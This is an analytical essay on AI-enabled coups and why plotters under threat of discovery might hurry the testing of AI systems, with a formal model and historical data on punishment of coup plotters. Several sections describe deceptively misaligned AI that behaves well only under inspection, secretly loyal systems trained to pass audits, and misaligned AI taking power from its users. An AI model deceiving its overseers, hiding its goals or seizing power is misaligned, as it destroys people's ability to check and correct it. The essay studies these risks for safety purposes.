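# Coup Plotters' Tolerance for Risk and the Danger of Misaligned AI

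## What the argument claims

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state or its armed forces to remove the sitting government. Until now, anyone planning one has needed officers to give the orders, soldiers to follow them, and officials to keep working afterward. Some researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence expect AI systems to become able to do that work. If they are right, a plotter could manage with very few allies, and would depend on the AI much as earlier plotters depended on their troops.

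An AI system can have goals that nobody intended, and finding them takes patient testing. Coup plotters face prison or death if they fail and must act before anyone learns of their plan, so they may use a system without properly checking its goals. If those goals turn out to be bad, the harm would reach far beyond the plotters.

### Coups and self-coups

Most scholars who count coups use a definition close to the one in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which covers illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. Because the perpetrators must come from within the state, the definition excludes popular uprisings and foreign invasions, such as the Tanzanian invasion that drove out Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, in 1979. It includes the overthrow of the Iranian prime minister Mosaddeq in 1953 because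 Iranians carried it out, although it would probably not have happened without the CIA. An attempt can count as a coup even if nobody dies. It succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the men who deposed the Soviet president Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne still use this definition in the online list they update.

Powell and Thyne count only overt coup attempts. They leave out plots and rumours, partly because the press often misses them and partly because governments invent them as an excuse for repression. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and it remains unclear whether they would ever have acted. This exclusion matters for the argument about AI, which is largely about what plotters do before they act openly, the stage of a coup for which the historical record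 is weakest.

In a self-coup, a leader already in office tries illegally to keep or extend power. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their list of candidates because the leader made the attempt. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, built a separate database and verified 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022. He counts only rapid power grabs, not the slow erosion of checks on a leader.

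This distinction is hard to apply in practice. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Filan asked Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research institute Forethought, to explain coups to a listener who knew nothing about them. Davidson's best example of a coup from the top was Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. He could not name a single day when the change happened.

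### AI-enabled coups

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by one person or a small group that relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the fullest treatment in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They have in mind systems much more capable than those of 2025, able to outperform the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the leading AI projects. The head of a private company stands outside the state, so a company's seizure of power would not appear in a conventional list of coups. Davidson told Filan that companies have rarely staged coups, and that the known cases mostly involve rich American firms operating in poor countries.

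The argument starts from how much an ordinary plotter needs other people. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, described a military coup to Filan as a contest over expectations. Soldiers do not want to shoot one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side. The plotters take the radio station, announce that the army is behind them, and count on nobody contradicting them, which makes the announcement look true. Sometimes they gather the senior commanders, tell them everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

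A plotter who needs other people's help gives them a chance to refuse. Davidson noted that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to as well, which makes their active help very hard to get. A head of state who wants to escape legal limits also has to offer supporters an ideology or justification to rally behind. Replacing soldiers with robots and officials with software would remove the need to persuade anyone, but the plotter would then depend on the AI alone to carry out the plan faithfully.

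### Misalignment, AI takeover and secret loyalty

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that the people directing it did not intend. Suppose a shop trains a chatbot to earn high ratings from customers. The chatbot learns that customers give top marks when it promises them a refund, so it begins to promise refunds that the shop does not offer. It does this because its training rewarded high ratings instead of the good service the shop wanted, not because anyone asked it to or broke into the system.

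A shop whose AI system misbehaves will notice once customers start demanding their money. A system that behaves well only when its supervisors are checking is much harder to catch. Researchers call this deceptive misalignment. The extreme outcome is AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain power for themselves against the will of all humans, including any plotters who used them.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group that someone has trained into an AI system. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. If the shop's manager had deliberately trained the chatbot to steer customers quietly towards his brother's business, that would be a secret loyalty. Misalignment is unintended, but it can look the same from the outside, since in both cases the system behaves one way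 under inspection and has another aim.

Filan thought this similarity should frighten plotters. A company that builds a secretly loyal AI has shown that an AI can hide its goals, so it should wonder whether the same AI is hiding different goals from the company. Davidson was not convinced, because the company would have coached the AI to pass outsiders' tests, and passing those is little evidence that it could pass harder tests it had never seen. The company could keep such tests for its own use. That is a fair answer, but it assumes the plotters have the time and staff to develop a second set of tests and run them properly.

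### Why relying on AI exposes the plotters

Davidson and colleagues argue that a small group could use AI to attempt a coup whether or not anyone solves alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what a person wants. If developers solve it, the group can align powerful systems to itself. If they fail without noticing, the group may attempt a coup with deceptively misaligned systems, and may even succeed until those systems take power themselves. The paper adds that plotters are less likely to use an obviously misaligned system. That narrows the danger to faults the plotters have not found, so it matters how much they test.

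Davidson described to Filan a president with a robot army. A president who knew the AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it control of the army, but one who wrongly believed it was loyal might well do so and stage a coup, which would make an AI takeover easier.

His co-author Lukas Finnveden identified a further difficulty in a 2025 online discussion of their work. Plotters have to trust the AI to seize power for them, he wrote, and they cannot easily use humans to keep it in check at the same time, because most humans oppose what the plotters want. He was arguing about whether a successful coup would mean less AI risk afterwards, but this point does not depend on the answer.

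Many people ordinarily check an AI system, including engineers who read its records, outside testers, and colleagues with no stake in the result. In a plot, any of them could become an informer. Davidson's interview gives the example of a company that has planted a secret loyalty in its AI. The company would worry that someone might run a new kind of test on a stored copy five years later and expose the scheme, so it would want to lock the system away and prevent any test it had not approved. The plotters could still run their own tests in private, but they would lose the checks they had not thought of themselves.

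In reply to a reader in the same online discussion, Davidson made the general claim that anyone who attempted a takeover would take actions that greatly raise the risk from AI. His examples were training systems to hide their loyalties and pass inspections, releasing them widely without proper safeguards, bringing one company's systems into the armed forces, and carrying out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them or having anyone independent vet them. He offered this informed opinion briefly and without evidence, to support a different conclusion, that work against human takeovers does not usually make AI takeover more likely.

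Davidson's examples also mix two sources of danger. Some of the risk comes with the method, because even a careful plotter who replaces soldiers with machines has to rely on the machines and hide their purpose. The rest depends on how much care the plotter takes. His list doesn't explain why a plotter would take less care than the situation allows, so the argument needs claims about motive.

### The premises

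Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI-enabled coup gives AI systems work that human supporters used to do, so a misaligned system could keep the power it was supposed to win for the plotters.
2. Testing and correction reduce the chance that the AI is misaligned, but they take time, and some chance remains whenever the plotters stop.
3. Governments punish people severely for a failed coup or a discovered plot.
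4. Each month of preparation gives someone another opportunity to discover the plot, so the plotters face a deadline without knowing its date.
5. Success pays far more than giving up.
6. Therefore plotters test for less time than they otherwise would, and act while the chance of misalignment is still higher.

Historians can test the claims about punishment, discovery and the size of the prize by studying what happened to coup plotters who failed, how plots came to light and what the winners gained. Past coups offer no evidence about the claims that AI will do the supporters' work and that testing reduces misalignment only gradually. Evidence on those has to come from what testers find, and fail to find, in actual systems. The conclusion needs both kinds of claim. If a week of testing could settle whether a system was safe, even a terrified plotter would have time for it, and if no amount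 of testing helped, rushing would not increase the danger.

Severe punishment should discourage most people from plotting. It can make plotters hastier only once a plot exists, when they may think betrayal by the AI would be little worse than arrest. A larger prize can make a poor gamble worth taking, but it also gives plotters more reason to make sure the AI is loyal first, because a misaligned AI would keep the prize.

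Fear of discovery is the most obvious reason for plotters to hurry, but it affects some more than others. Davidson observed that a president who extends his power step by step acts openly and claims a legitimate reason for each move, so he has no secret plot to be discovered. A general plotting against the government, or an executive building secret loyalties into AI systems, could be exposed. The argument therefore fits conspiracies better than gradual self-coups, although Davidson thinks a coup from the top may face fewer technical obstacles than one by a company.

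Filan objected that a coup would be a bad bet for a risk-averse head of an AI company who is 95% confident that the company's system has no hidden aims of its own. Such people seem to lead comfortable lives, he said, and starting a coup would carry a one-in-twenty chance of causing an AI disaster. Davidson replied that the company might already have accepted such a risk, perhaps 5% or perhaps 0.5%, when it decided to release the system for ordinary use. Training the system to be loyal to its maker would not obviously make it more likely to be misaligned.

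Filan answered that a coup plan also involves spreading the system further and giving it more power than the company otherwise would. Davidson called this a good point he had not thought of. He agreed that a plotter would want to get the AI into use faster than rival companies, since a rival whose systems controlled half the military could block the coup. He also agreed that a company that feared misalignment would have a reason to hold back. He still expected companies to spread their systems widely whether or not anyone was plotting a coup.

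That exchange leaves the argument stronger than Filan intended. His objection holds for people who have not yet begun plotting and can still choose the comfortable life, but it applies much less to plotters who have already recruited others or tampered with a system, because stopping may no longer make them safe. Davidson's concession also matters, because if a coup requires faster and wider use of the AI than ordinary business does, plotters run more risk from any given chance of misalignment. This is true even if they judge that chance exactly as an open developer would (that is, a company or government project whose AI work is lawful and publicly known). How much testing they would give up depends on how quickly testing reduces the chance of misalignment and how quickly the danger of discovery grows.

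## A model of how long a plotter would test the AI

A plotter who spends another month testing gets a safer AI, but also gives other people another month to discover the plot. A simple model can show when a calculating plotter would stop testing. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured how fast tests remove misalignment or how soon such a plot would be discovered. The model is useful because it separates the factors that shorten testing from those that only affect whether anyone starts a plot.

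### Setting up the choice

A plotter has an AI system that may be misaligned and spends T months testing and correcting it before acting. If someone discovers the plot during those months, the plotter loses P (prison or worse). Otherwise the plotter acts, gaining W if the AI works as intended and losing M if it is misaligned. Gains and losses are measured against the life the plotter would have had without plotting, and M covers only the plotter's own loss.

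The discovery rate, h, is the chance per month that someone discovers the plot. The chance that the plot is still secret after T months is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. With h = 0.05, a plot has about a 95% chance of staying secret for one month and a 74% chance of staying secret for six.

The learning rate, k, is the speed at which testing and correction reduce the chance of misalignment. If that chance is m₀ at the start, then after T months it is

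m(T) = m₀ × e^(−kT)

With k = 0.5 a month, each month of testing removes about 39% of the remaining risk, so the risk halves every six weeks. Other models of AI development use a similar curve. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states racing to build artificial general intelligence, where the chance that the AI is aligned rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. A state that deploys without any safety research is almost certain to get a misaligned system. The plotter's model doesn't assume this, since m₀ can be any number.

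The plotter's expected payoff has two parts. With probability 1 − e^(−hT), someone discovers the plot in time and the plotter gets −P. With probability e^(−hT), the plotter acts and can expect (1 − m)W − mM. Adding the two and collecting terms gives

Expected payoff = −P + e^(−hT) × [(W + P) − m(T) × (W + M)]

To find the best moment to stop, compare what a little more testing brings with what it costs. Testing lowers the risk at a rate of k × m a month, and removing risk is worth W + M, the difference between winning and being betrayed. The benefit per month is therefore km(W + M). The cost is the chance h of discovery, multiplied by what discovery would take away. The plotter would lose the expected result of acting now, W − m(W + M), and suffer P as well. Testing is worth continuing until benefit and cost are equal:

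km(W + M) = h(W + P) − hm(W + M)

Moving the last term to the left gives

m(h + k)(W + M) = h(W + P)

and dividing through gives the accepted misalignment risk, m*, the chance of misalignment that remains when the plotter stops testing and acts:

m* = h/(h + k) × (W + P)/(W + M)

As m falls, the benefit of more testing shrinks and the downside grows, so the two are equal only at m*. The plotter reaches that point after (1/k) × ln(m₀/m*) months, where ln is the natural logarithm. If m₀ is below m*, the plotter acts at once.

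The starting risk does not affect m*. With k = 0.5, a plotter who starts with a 100% risk of misalignment tests 1.4 months longer than one who starts at 50%, but both stop at the same risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached an equation of nearly the same form in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks how long people alive today should wait for safer AI before launching a system far more capable than any human, given that some of them will die while they wait. His model has a death rate of one in forty a year in place of the plotter's risk of discovery. The same arithmetic would apply to a developer who fears that a rival will launch first.

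### A worked case

Suppose the AI has an even chance of being misaligned at the start (m₀ = 0.5), the learning rate is 0.5 a month, and W, P and M all equal 1. The plotter would then gain as much from success as they would lose from either kind of failure.

For a discovery rate of 0.05, h/(h + k) is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, and (W + P)/(W + M) is 1, so m* is 9%. Testing takes 3.4 months to lower the chance that the AI is misaligned from 50% to 9%, and the plot has an 84% chance of staying secret for that long. The expected payoff is −1 + 0.84 × (2 − 0.18), or 0.53. The chance that a plot, once begun, ends with the launch of a misaligned AI is 0.84 × 0.09, or 7.7% using unrounded figures. The table also shows results for a lower and a higher discovery rate.

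| Discovery rate per month (h) | Accepted misalignment risk (m*) | Months of testing | Chance of discovery before acting | Expected payoff | Chance that a plot already begun ends in a misaligned launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 6.5 | 6% | 0.84 | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 3.4 | 16% | 0.53 | 7.7% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 1.1 | 20% | 0.14 | 23% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the discovery rate rises twentyfold, but the chance of catching the plotter in time rises only from 6% to 20% because the plotter hurries in response. The chance of a misaligned launch grows about twelvefold.

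Better detection therefore has two opposing effects. It lowers the expected payoff of plotting from 0.84 to 0.14, so it should reduce the number of plots. But it also makes the plotters who persist more dangerous. If a government raised the discovery rate from 0.05 to 0.2, the number of plots would have to fall by about two-thirds just to keep the number of misaligned launches the same. Whether deterrence is that strong depends on how many potential plotters are close to indifferent about plotting, which can't be determined from the model. The government would still gain something, since the share of plots that end with the plotter in power and a loyal AI would fall from 77% to 57%.

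### What punishment and the prize change

A harsher penalty has a similar effect. With W and M still at 1 and the discovery rate at 0.05, raising P from 1 to 3 raises the risk of misalignment the plotter accepts from 9% to 18%, and the plotter tests for two months. At P = 5, the plotter accepts a 27% risk and tests for 1.2 months. The expected payoff is 0.53 at P = 1, 0.29 at P = 3 and 0.13 at P = 5. Someone who needs a payoff of at least 0.4 to overcome fear or conscience would therefore join the plot at P = 1 but not at P = 3 or P = 5, while those who still go ahead test less.

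This depends on the penalty for discovery, P, rising while the loss from a misaligned AI, M, stays the same. If the two are equal, (W + P)/(W + M) is 1 and only h and k matter. That may be roughly true for a plotter who expects to be shot if discovered and killed by the AI if it is misaligned. Since both failures are equally bad, such a plotter does best by maximising the chance of winning, which is 77% in the middle row of the table. The size of the penalty then affects whether the plot is worth starting, but not how carefully the plotter prepares. At a discovery rate of 0.05, the plot is no longer worth starting once P and M are a little more than three times W.

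So severe punishment makes plotters hasty only if they fear being caught more than they fear the AI.

A larger prize, W, raises the accepted risk if M is greater than P but lowers it if P is greater than M, so it is not always a reason for haste. With P = 1 and M = 9, raising W from 1 to 10 increases m* from 1.8% to 5.3%. With P = 3 and M = 1, the same change lowers m* from 18% to 11%. In both cases the accepted risk moves towards h/(h + k), the value it would have if neither kind of failure were worse than the other. Of the three reasons for expecting less testing, only the fear of discovery always reduces testing, because a higher h raises m* whatever the payoffs are.

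### What the plotter loses if the AI is misaligned

The result depends heavily on M, which is the hardest quantity to estimate. At a discovery rate of 0.05, raising M from 1 to 9 lowers the accepted risk from 9% to 1.8%. A plotter with the higher M, who dreads betrayal by the AI, tests for 6.6 months despite a 28% chance of discovery in that time.

The model gives a reason for the remark by Davidson and colleagues that plotters are less likely to use an obviously misaligned AI. A plotter who knows that the system is misaligned is certain to lose M by acting and loses nothing by giving up. The remark holds as long as M is greater than the loss from giving up. For a plotter whom the authorities have already exposed, giving up may be worse than acting, so even a system with known faults could look worth using.

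A deceptively misaligned AI may give the plotter some time in office before it takes over, which lowers M. An ageing plotter who expects ten good years before the takeover may prefer that to never ruling, in which case M is negative. With M = −0.5 and the other numbers as in the middle row of the table, the accepted risk is 36% and testing lasts less than three weeks. This case is extreme but not absurd, since leaders often discount what happens after they are gone.

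An AI takeover also might not kill the plotter. Bostrom considers it far from certain that all humans would die if someone deployed a misaligned superintelligence. A plotter who shares that view may well prefer the AI's rule to prison. But a general who wants to save his country, or who has children, could regard AI takeover as far worse than his own execution, and his M would be large.

The formula leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose an AI takeover did a thousand times as much harm to other people as to the plotter, and the plotter gave that harm full weight. M would be 1,001. At a discovery rate of 0.05, the accepted risk would be about 0.02%, and reaching it would take nearly sixteen months of testing. By then the chance of discovery would be so high that the expected payoff would be −0.18. The plotter would do better not to attempt the coup, even without counting the harm a successful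 coup would do. A person who cared that much about others would therefore not be among the model's plotters.

### Tullock's rebel and the plotter

The economist Gordon Tullock gave a reason for leaving effects on the public out of the calculation. In *The paradox of revolution* (1971), he argued that people deciding whether to join a revolution think mainly of their private rewards and punishments, even if they care about the common good. "The discounted value of the rewards and punishment is the crucial factor," he wrote.

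Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, give a simplified version of Tullock's reasoning. Overthrowing a regime would be worth V to a person, and joining the rebellion has an expected cost of C. If the rebels would win anyway, the person gets V without joining, and if they would lose anyway, joining achieves nothing. Joining helps only if one more rebel would tip the balance. If the probability of that is p, the expected gain from joining is pV − C. In a mass uprising p is tiny, so the gain is negative and each person waits for others to take the risk. Tullock also included a private reward for taking part in a successful revolt and an "entertainment value", reasoning that people will run small risks for fun.

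The people most likely to overthrow a government are therefore the few who can expect office or money from its successor. In *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, Apolte (2015) concludes from Tullock's work that coups are the rule, though a myth of mass participation sometimes grows up around them. This supports using private payoffs in a model of coup plotters. In what Apolte calls the "Tullock case", plotters are rewarded only if the government falls and punished only if it survives. The plotter's model reduces to this case when M equals P. With AI, the plotter can also lose after the government has fallen.

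Apolte's rebels also watch one another. The more people they expect to turn disloyal, the lower their chance of punishment, so a small change in expectations can set off a cascade of disloyalty. A plotter who relies on AI rather than supporters has no other rebels to wait for and watches test results instead.

Tullock's reason for ignoring the public does not apply to the plotter, however, because he made an exception for anyone who feels that their own participation will greatly influence the outcome. A lone plotter with a powerful AI is such a person. Stopping the tests after three months instead of six could determine whether millions of people come to harm. The model leaves out this harm because it assumes a selfish plotter, and it depends on that assumption more than Tullock's model did.

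In *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*, the philosopher Tännsjö (2007) argues that Tullock was wrong even about ordinary rebels. If one person's participation has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive, but success would improve several million lives, someone who cares about all of those people has good reason to take part. This applies even more strongly to the plotter, whose influence is large. Even a little concern for others would lengthen testing considerably. But if the plotter believes the coup would benefit the public, concern for others increases W as well as M.

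Some revolutionaries do not seem to have sought private rewards. Courtois and colleagues point to Lenin, who told an audience in Zurich in January 1917 that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution, and to Daniel Ortega, who days before the Sandinista victory in Nicaragua doubted he would live to see it. For people like these, P may be small, since they have already accepted that they might die. But a misaligned AI would ruin the cause as well as the person, which makes M large. A small P and a large M both lower the accepted risk in the formula, so a sincere fanatic might test more carefully than an opportunist. This conclusion is tentative, because fanatics may also be quicker to believe that their AI shares their aims.

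### Where the model is too simple

The model assumes that testing reduces risk at a constant rate, but Bostrom expects safety to improve quickly for perhaps weeks or months once researchers have the finished system, then more slowly as they run out of easy problems. Suppose k is 2 in the first month and 0.1 afterwards. With h = 0.05 and the payoffs all equal to 1, the plotter tests for exactly one month and stops with the risk at 6.8%, because further gains would come too slowly to justify the danger of more testing. So a plotter might do the first month's work thoroughly but never start on the difficult problems.

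Bostrom found that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, and the same holds for the plotter. With a learning rate of k = 2, the plotter tests for 1.5 months and stops at a risk of 2.4%, while with k = 0.06 it tests for 1.6 months and stops at 45%. An investigator who knew only how long a group had tested its AI therefore could not tell which kind of plot it was.

The value of k depends on how much computing power and expertise the plotter puts into safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses a pause in which a developer moves its research computing to safety, and safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. If a plotter could speed up learning by the same factor, the accepted risk in the middle row of the table would fall from 9% to 4.4%, and testing would take 2.2 months instead of 3.4. But a plotter inside a company would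 have to explain the diverted machines to colleagues, so h might rise along with k. The paper also allows for stronger models making safety research more productive, and for safety knowledge losing value as development moves on. A plotter who switched to a better model halfway through would have a better research assistant, but some of the earlier test results would no longer apply.

The discovery rate will not be constant either. A plotter who knows that auditors are coming in March has a strong reason to act in February, however the testing is going. The model also lets the plotter act on the first day, but even a rushed coup needs some preparation. Finally, the model assumes that a loyal AI always wins. Adding a chance of defeat lowers the payoff, but it does not change the accepted risk if defeat, discovery and betrayal are equally bad for the plotter.

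A more serious weakness is that the model assumes the plotter knows the odds. The formula actually describes what the plotter believes. Suppose the plotter thinks the starting risk is 20% when it is 50%. With h = 0.05, the plotter stops testing after 1.6 months, believing the risk has fallen to 9% when it is 23%. This error is easy to imagine. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes actors who justify speeding up by their belief that they are better at safety than others.

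The danger is greater if the tests mislead, as they would with a deceptively misaligned system. The plotter's estimate of the risk would fall each month while the real risk stayed at 50%, so the plotter would need better tests rather than more time. After 3.4 months the plotter would act, believing the risk to be 9%, and the chance that the plot ended in a misaligned launch would be 42% instead of 7.7%.

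The best plan changes when tests give information about the risk. In a later version of Bostrom's model, the decision-maker does not know how dangerous the system is. The chance of catastrophe could be any of seven levels, from 1% to 99%. A test fails with a probability equal to the current risk, so repeated failures indicate a very dangerous system, though the tests can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then to launch quickly after a run of passes and delay after failures. A plotter with a discovery rate of 0.2 could wait for very few test results. Responding to results this way helps only if the person in charge is willing to delay when a test fails.

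Finally, there may be several plotters, with different amounts to lose. If two have P = 1 and a third has P = 5, then with M = 1 and h = 0.05 the first two would test until the risk fell to 9%, while the third would stop at 27%. They could negotiate, but if any of them can start the coup alone, the one with the highest P determines when it starts.

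## What coup plotters gain, and what happens when they fail

About half of all coup attempts fail, often partly through bad luck such as the weather, according to The Journal of Politics blog's *The Morning After*. The plotters who survive are then at the mercy of the government they tried to remove. The argument about AI relies on the assumptions that failed plotters are punished severely and that successful ones gain far more than they would have by giving up. Most failed plotters seem to face prison or death, but a large minority are treated more leniently. Success is also less secure than it looks, especially for the leader's accomplices.

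### How severely governments punish failed plotters

De Bruin and Sullivan (2025), in *How Jair Bolsonaro plotted to steal Brazil’s 2022 election*, cite an estimate that governments imprisoned or executed slightly over 60% of the conspirators in failed coups between 1950 and 2010. *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account*, written by political scientists for Talking Points Memo in September 2025, cites an estimate that 40% of conspirators suffer relatively light punishment. The two figures are probably complementary parts of the same estimate, so they should not count as independent evidence.

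The estimate puts five years in prison and a firing squad in the same category. This seriously limits its use for judging P, the plotter's loss if someone discovers the plot, because a person who expects to be free in five years has much less to fear than one who expects to be shot. "Light" punishment also covers a wide range, from a demotion that might matter little to a captain to an exile that could cost a president almost everything. The political scientists also mention dismissal without trial, and they describe exile as an especially popular choice.

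Any such estimate also depends on who is counted as a plotter. An officer who promised to bring his battalion but stayed in barracks when the coup began to falter may escape notice, and leaving him out makes failure look more dangerous than it was. People who took no part may also be counted. Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019), in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, argue that a failed coup shows a government who its opponents are and gives it a pretext to purge people who weren't involved. If historians rely on the government's account, they will record some of those people as conspirators.

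The estimate also differs from the model in another way. It covers coups that plotters attempted, whereas P is the penalty for a plan discovered beforehand. A court might be more lenient about a plan that was never carried out, since nobody has died, but a dictator might not. In 1978 Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire, executed more than a dozen junior officers and civilians after his government uncovered an alleged plot.

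The fates of failed coup plotters range from death during the attempt to taking power soon afterward. Christian Malanga, an exiled former army captain, led a violent attempt to seize power in the Democratic Republic of Congo in May 2024 and died in the shootout. His American co-conspirators ended up with life sentences in April 2025. After part of Cameroon's Republican Guard rebelled in April 1984, the government executed most of the defecting officers or gave them long prison terms. Dumarsais Estimé, the president of Haiti, went into exile when his self-coup failed in May 1950, and died in the United States a few years later. Jerry Rawlings led a failed coup in Ghana in May 1979 and seized power in another the following month.

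### Who gets the harsher treatment

The consequences of failure depend heavily on the type of attempt. In democracies, leaders whose self-coups fail are usually impeached and removed, as Abdurrahman Wahid was in Indonesia in 2001, Lucio Gutiérrez in Ecuador in 2005 and Pedro Castillo in Peru in 2022. Only one leader of a failed self-coup in the political scientists' dataset, President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador, stayed in office. In February 2020 he brought armed soldiers into the legislature and threatened to dissolve it. He backed down for the time being and suffered no legal or political penalty, and his party won a legislative supermajority the next year.

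People who try to overthrow a government from below can expect worse, particularly when no independent court hears their case. The political scientists mention summary executions and death sentences from military tribunals or "people's courts". *Strategies of Repression*, which has the fullest evidence on when rulers use courts, studied 2,563 individual threats to rulers in seven African countries between 1957 and 1994. It found that rulers were more likely to put insiders on trial and to punish outsiders without a trial.

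Even together, these findings do not show that insiders get lighter sentences. The trials in the African study took place in autocracies, where a judge might simply announce the ruler's decision. A ruler may choose a trial because it frightens other insiders, and the sentence could still be death.

Rank also affects what happens to people after a failed coup. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, summarise research by Bokobza and colleagues on cabinet ministers after failed coups. Dictators were more likely to purge high-ranking ministers and those in strategic posts such as defence, and more likely to keep loyal and long-serving ones. The research includes ministers who had no part in the coup, so it mostly shows whom dictators fear after an attempt. Punishment at the bottom of the hierarchy can be uneven. Brazilian police detained some 2,100 people after the January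 2023 riots in Brasília, and by November 2024 courts had convicted 265 people of crimes connected with the riots.

It is hard to tell whether punishment has become milder over time, because the 60% estimate combines six decades. Mobutu's executions in 1978 and the life sentences of 2025 both come from what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but two cases from one country are too few to show a trend.

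### Brazil and South Korea

Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019, lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Police later formally accused Bolsonaro and 36 others of attempting a coup, in an 884-page report that described three years of plotting. According to the report, he called in the armed forces' commanders and showed them a draft decree to overturn the result. The navy commander and the defence minister supported the plan, but the army and air force commanders refused, which prevented the coup. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the congress, the supreme court and the presidential palace.

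The Supreme Federal Court heard more than 70 witnesses and convicted Bolsonaro and seven allies on 11 September 2025 (Green, 2025, *Bolsonaro conviction signals Brazil’s democratic resilience*). It sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison. At the time of the verdict, commentators expected him to appeal, and members of congress had already introduced a bill that could have given him an amnesty. Political scientists thought that even a pardon would leave him unable to run for president again.

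Yoon Suk Yeol, the president of South Korea, declared martial law in December 2024. The National Assembly impeached him on its second attempt, and he lost office in April 2025, about two years before his term was due to end. The political scientists count his removal among the typical outcomes of a failed self-coup. He also faced a criminal trial, and other leaders whom a dataset lists simply as "removed" may face one too.

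In both countries the full penalty came long after the event, so a count of plotters' fates made soon after a coup will miss some of the heaviest sentences. Powell and Thyne tentatively listed an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and promised to code its outcome within a week, but it usually takes much longer to learn what happened to the people involved.

### The penalty that plotters expect

A plotter deciding how long to test an AI system cannot know what sentence a court would pass, so the decision depends on the penalty the plotter expects. Brazil shows how far that expectation can differ from the actual sentence.

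The generals who ran Brazil's military regime from 1964 to 1985 never faced punishment. In December 2024 police arrested Walter Braga Netto, Bolsonaro's running mate, on charges of interfering with the investigation into the plot. De Bruin and Sullivan note that he was the first four-star general in the country's history to be arrested. The convictions of September 2025 were the first time Brazil had held former members of the military accountable for acts against the state, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Bolsonaro's Trial*. From Brazil's history, an officer considering the plan in late 2022 had little reason to expect a long prison sentence, and his estimate of P may have been far off.

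Plotters can also hope that a heavy sentence will not last. Hugo Chávez went to prison for leading a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and won the presidency in 1998. According to De Bruin and Sullivan, politicians recover more easily than soldiers because a dismissed officer loses the troops and weapons needed for another attempt, while a politician usually keeps some popular support. They also cite Donald Trump, who in their account tried to overturn his election defeat, escaped punishment and returned to office.

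A failed plotter may also hope that the government itself will fall. Earlier work by Thyne and Powell suggested that a failed coup roughly doubles the chance that an authoritarian regime will become democratic within the next three years. But Powell, Smith and Chacha examined the African cases one by one and found that some of the transitions had begun before the failed coup. Of the 13 cases worldwide in the earlier data, six also had a recent successful coup, which is a more likely cause of the transition. They conclude that a failed coup tends to push a country further in the direction it was already going. If so, a plotter who fails under a hardening dictatorship should not count on an early release.

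In the model, plotters who expect harsher punishment accept a higher risk of misalignment. As an illustration, suppose that success is worth 1 to the plotter, and that the loss is 1 from betrayal by the AI, 0.5 from light punishment, and 3 from prison or death. A plotter who expects a 60% chance of severe punishment and a 40% chance of light punishment has an expected loss from punishment, P, of 2. With the model's middle discovery rate, this plotter would stop testing at a 14% risk of misalignment. One who expects only dismissal or exile would stop at 7%.

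A history of impunity may therefore make plots more common but less hasty. Convictions like Bolsonaro's, which the political scientists expect to deter future plotters, may have the opposite effect. Plotters care less about punishment when they think failure is unlikely, and people who plot coups may be unusually confident.

### What success brings

In July 1968 officers and members of the Ba'ath Party overthrew the president of Iraq. Of the three main plotters, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr became president and prime minister, Salih Ammash became interior minister and Hardan al-Tikriti became defence minister. Within about two years another member of the ruling council, Saddam Hussein, had persuaded al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was planning his own coup. Al-Bakr dismissed al-Tikriti and later sent him into exile, and an assassin killed him in Kuwait. Al-Bakr then sent Ammash abroad as an ambassador. In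 1979 Hussein forced al-Bakr to resign and replaced him.

To find out how typical this was, Goldring and Matthews studied 289 members of 32 ruling bodies, such as military juntas and party politburos, that came to power through coups between 1948 and 2000. They counted a person as purged only if the leader expelled them from the ruling body and stripped them of every other powerful post. They also identified "key coup plotters", those who had a major part in planning or carrying out the coup. Saddam Hussein is not one of them, because his part in the 1968 coup was small.

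| Member of the ruling body | Number | Purged by the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key plotter from the military or security services | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Other member from the military or security services | 114 | 4 | 4% |
| Civilian key plotter | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Other civilian | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| All members | 289 | 31 | 11% |

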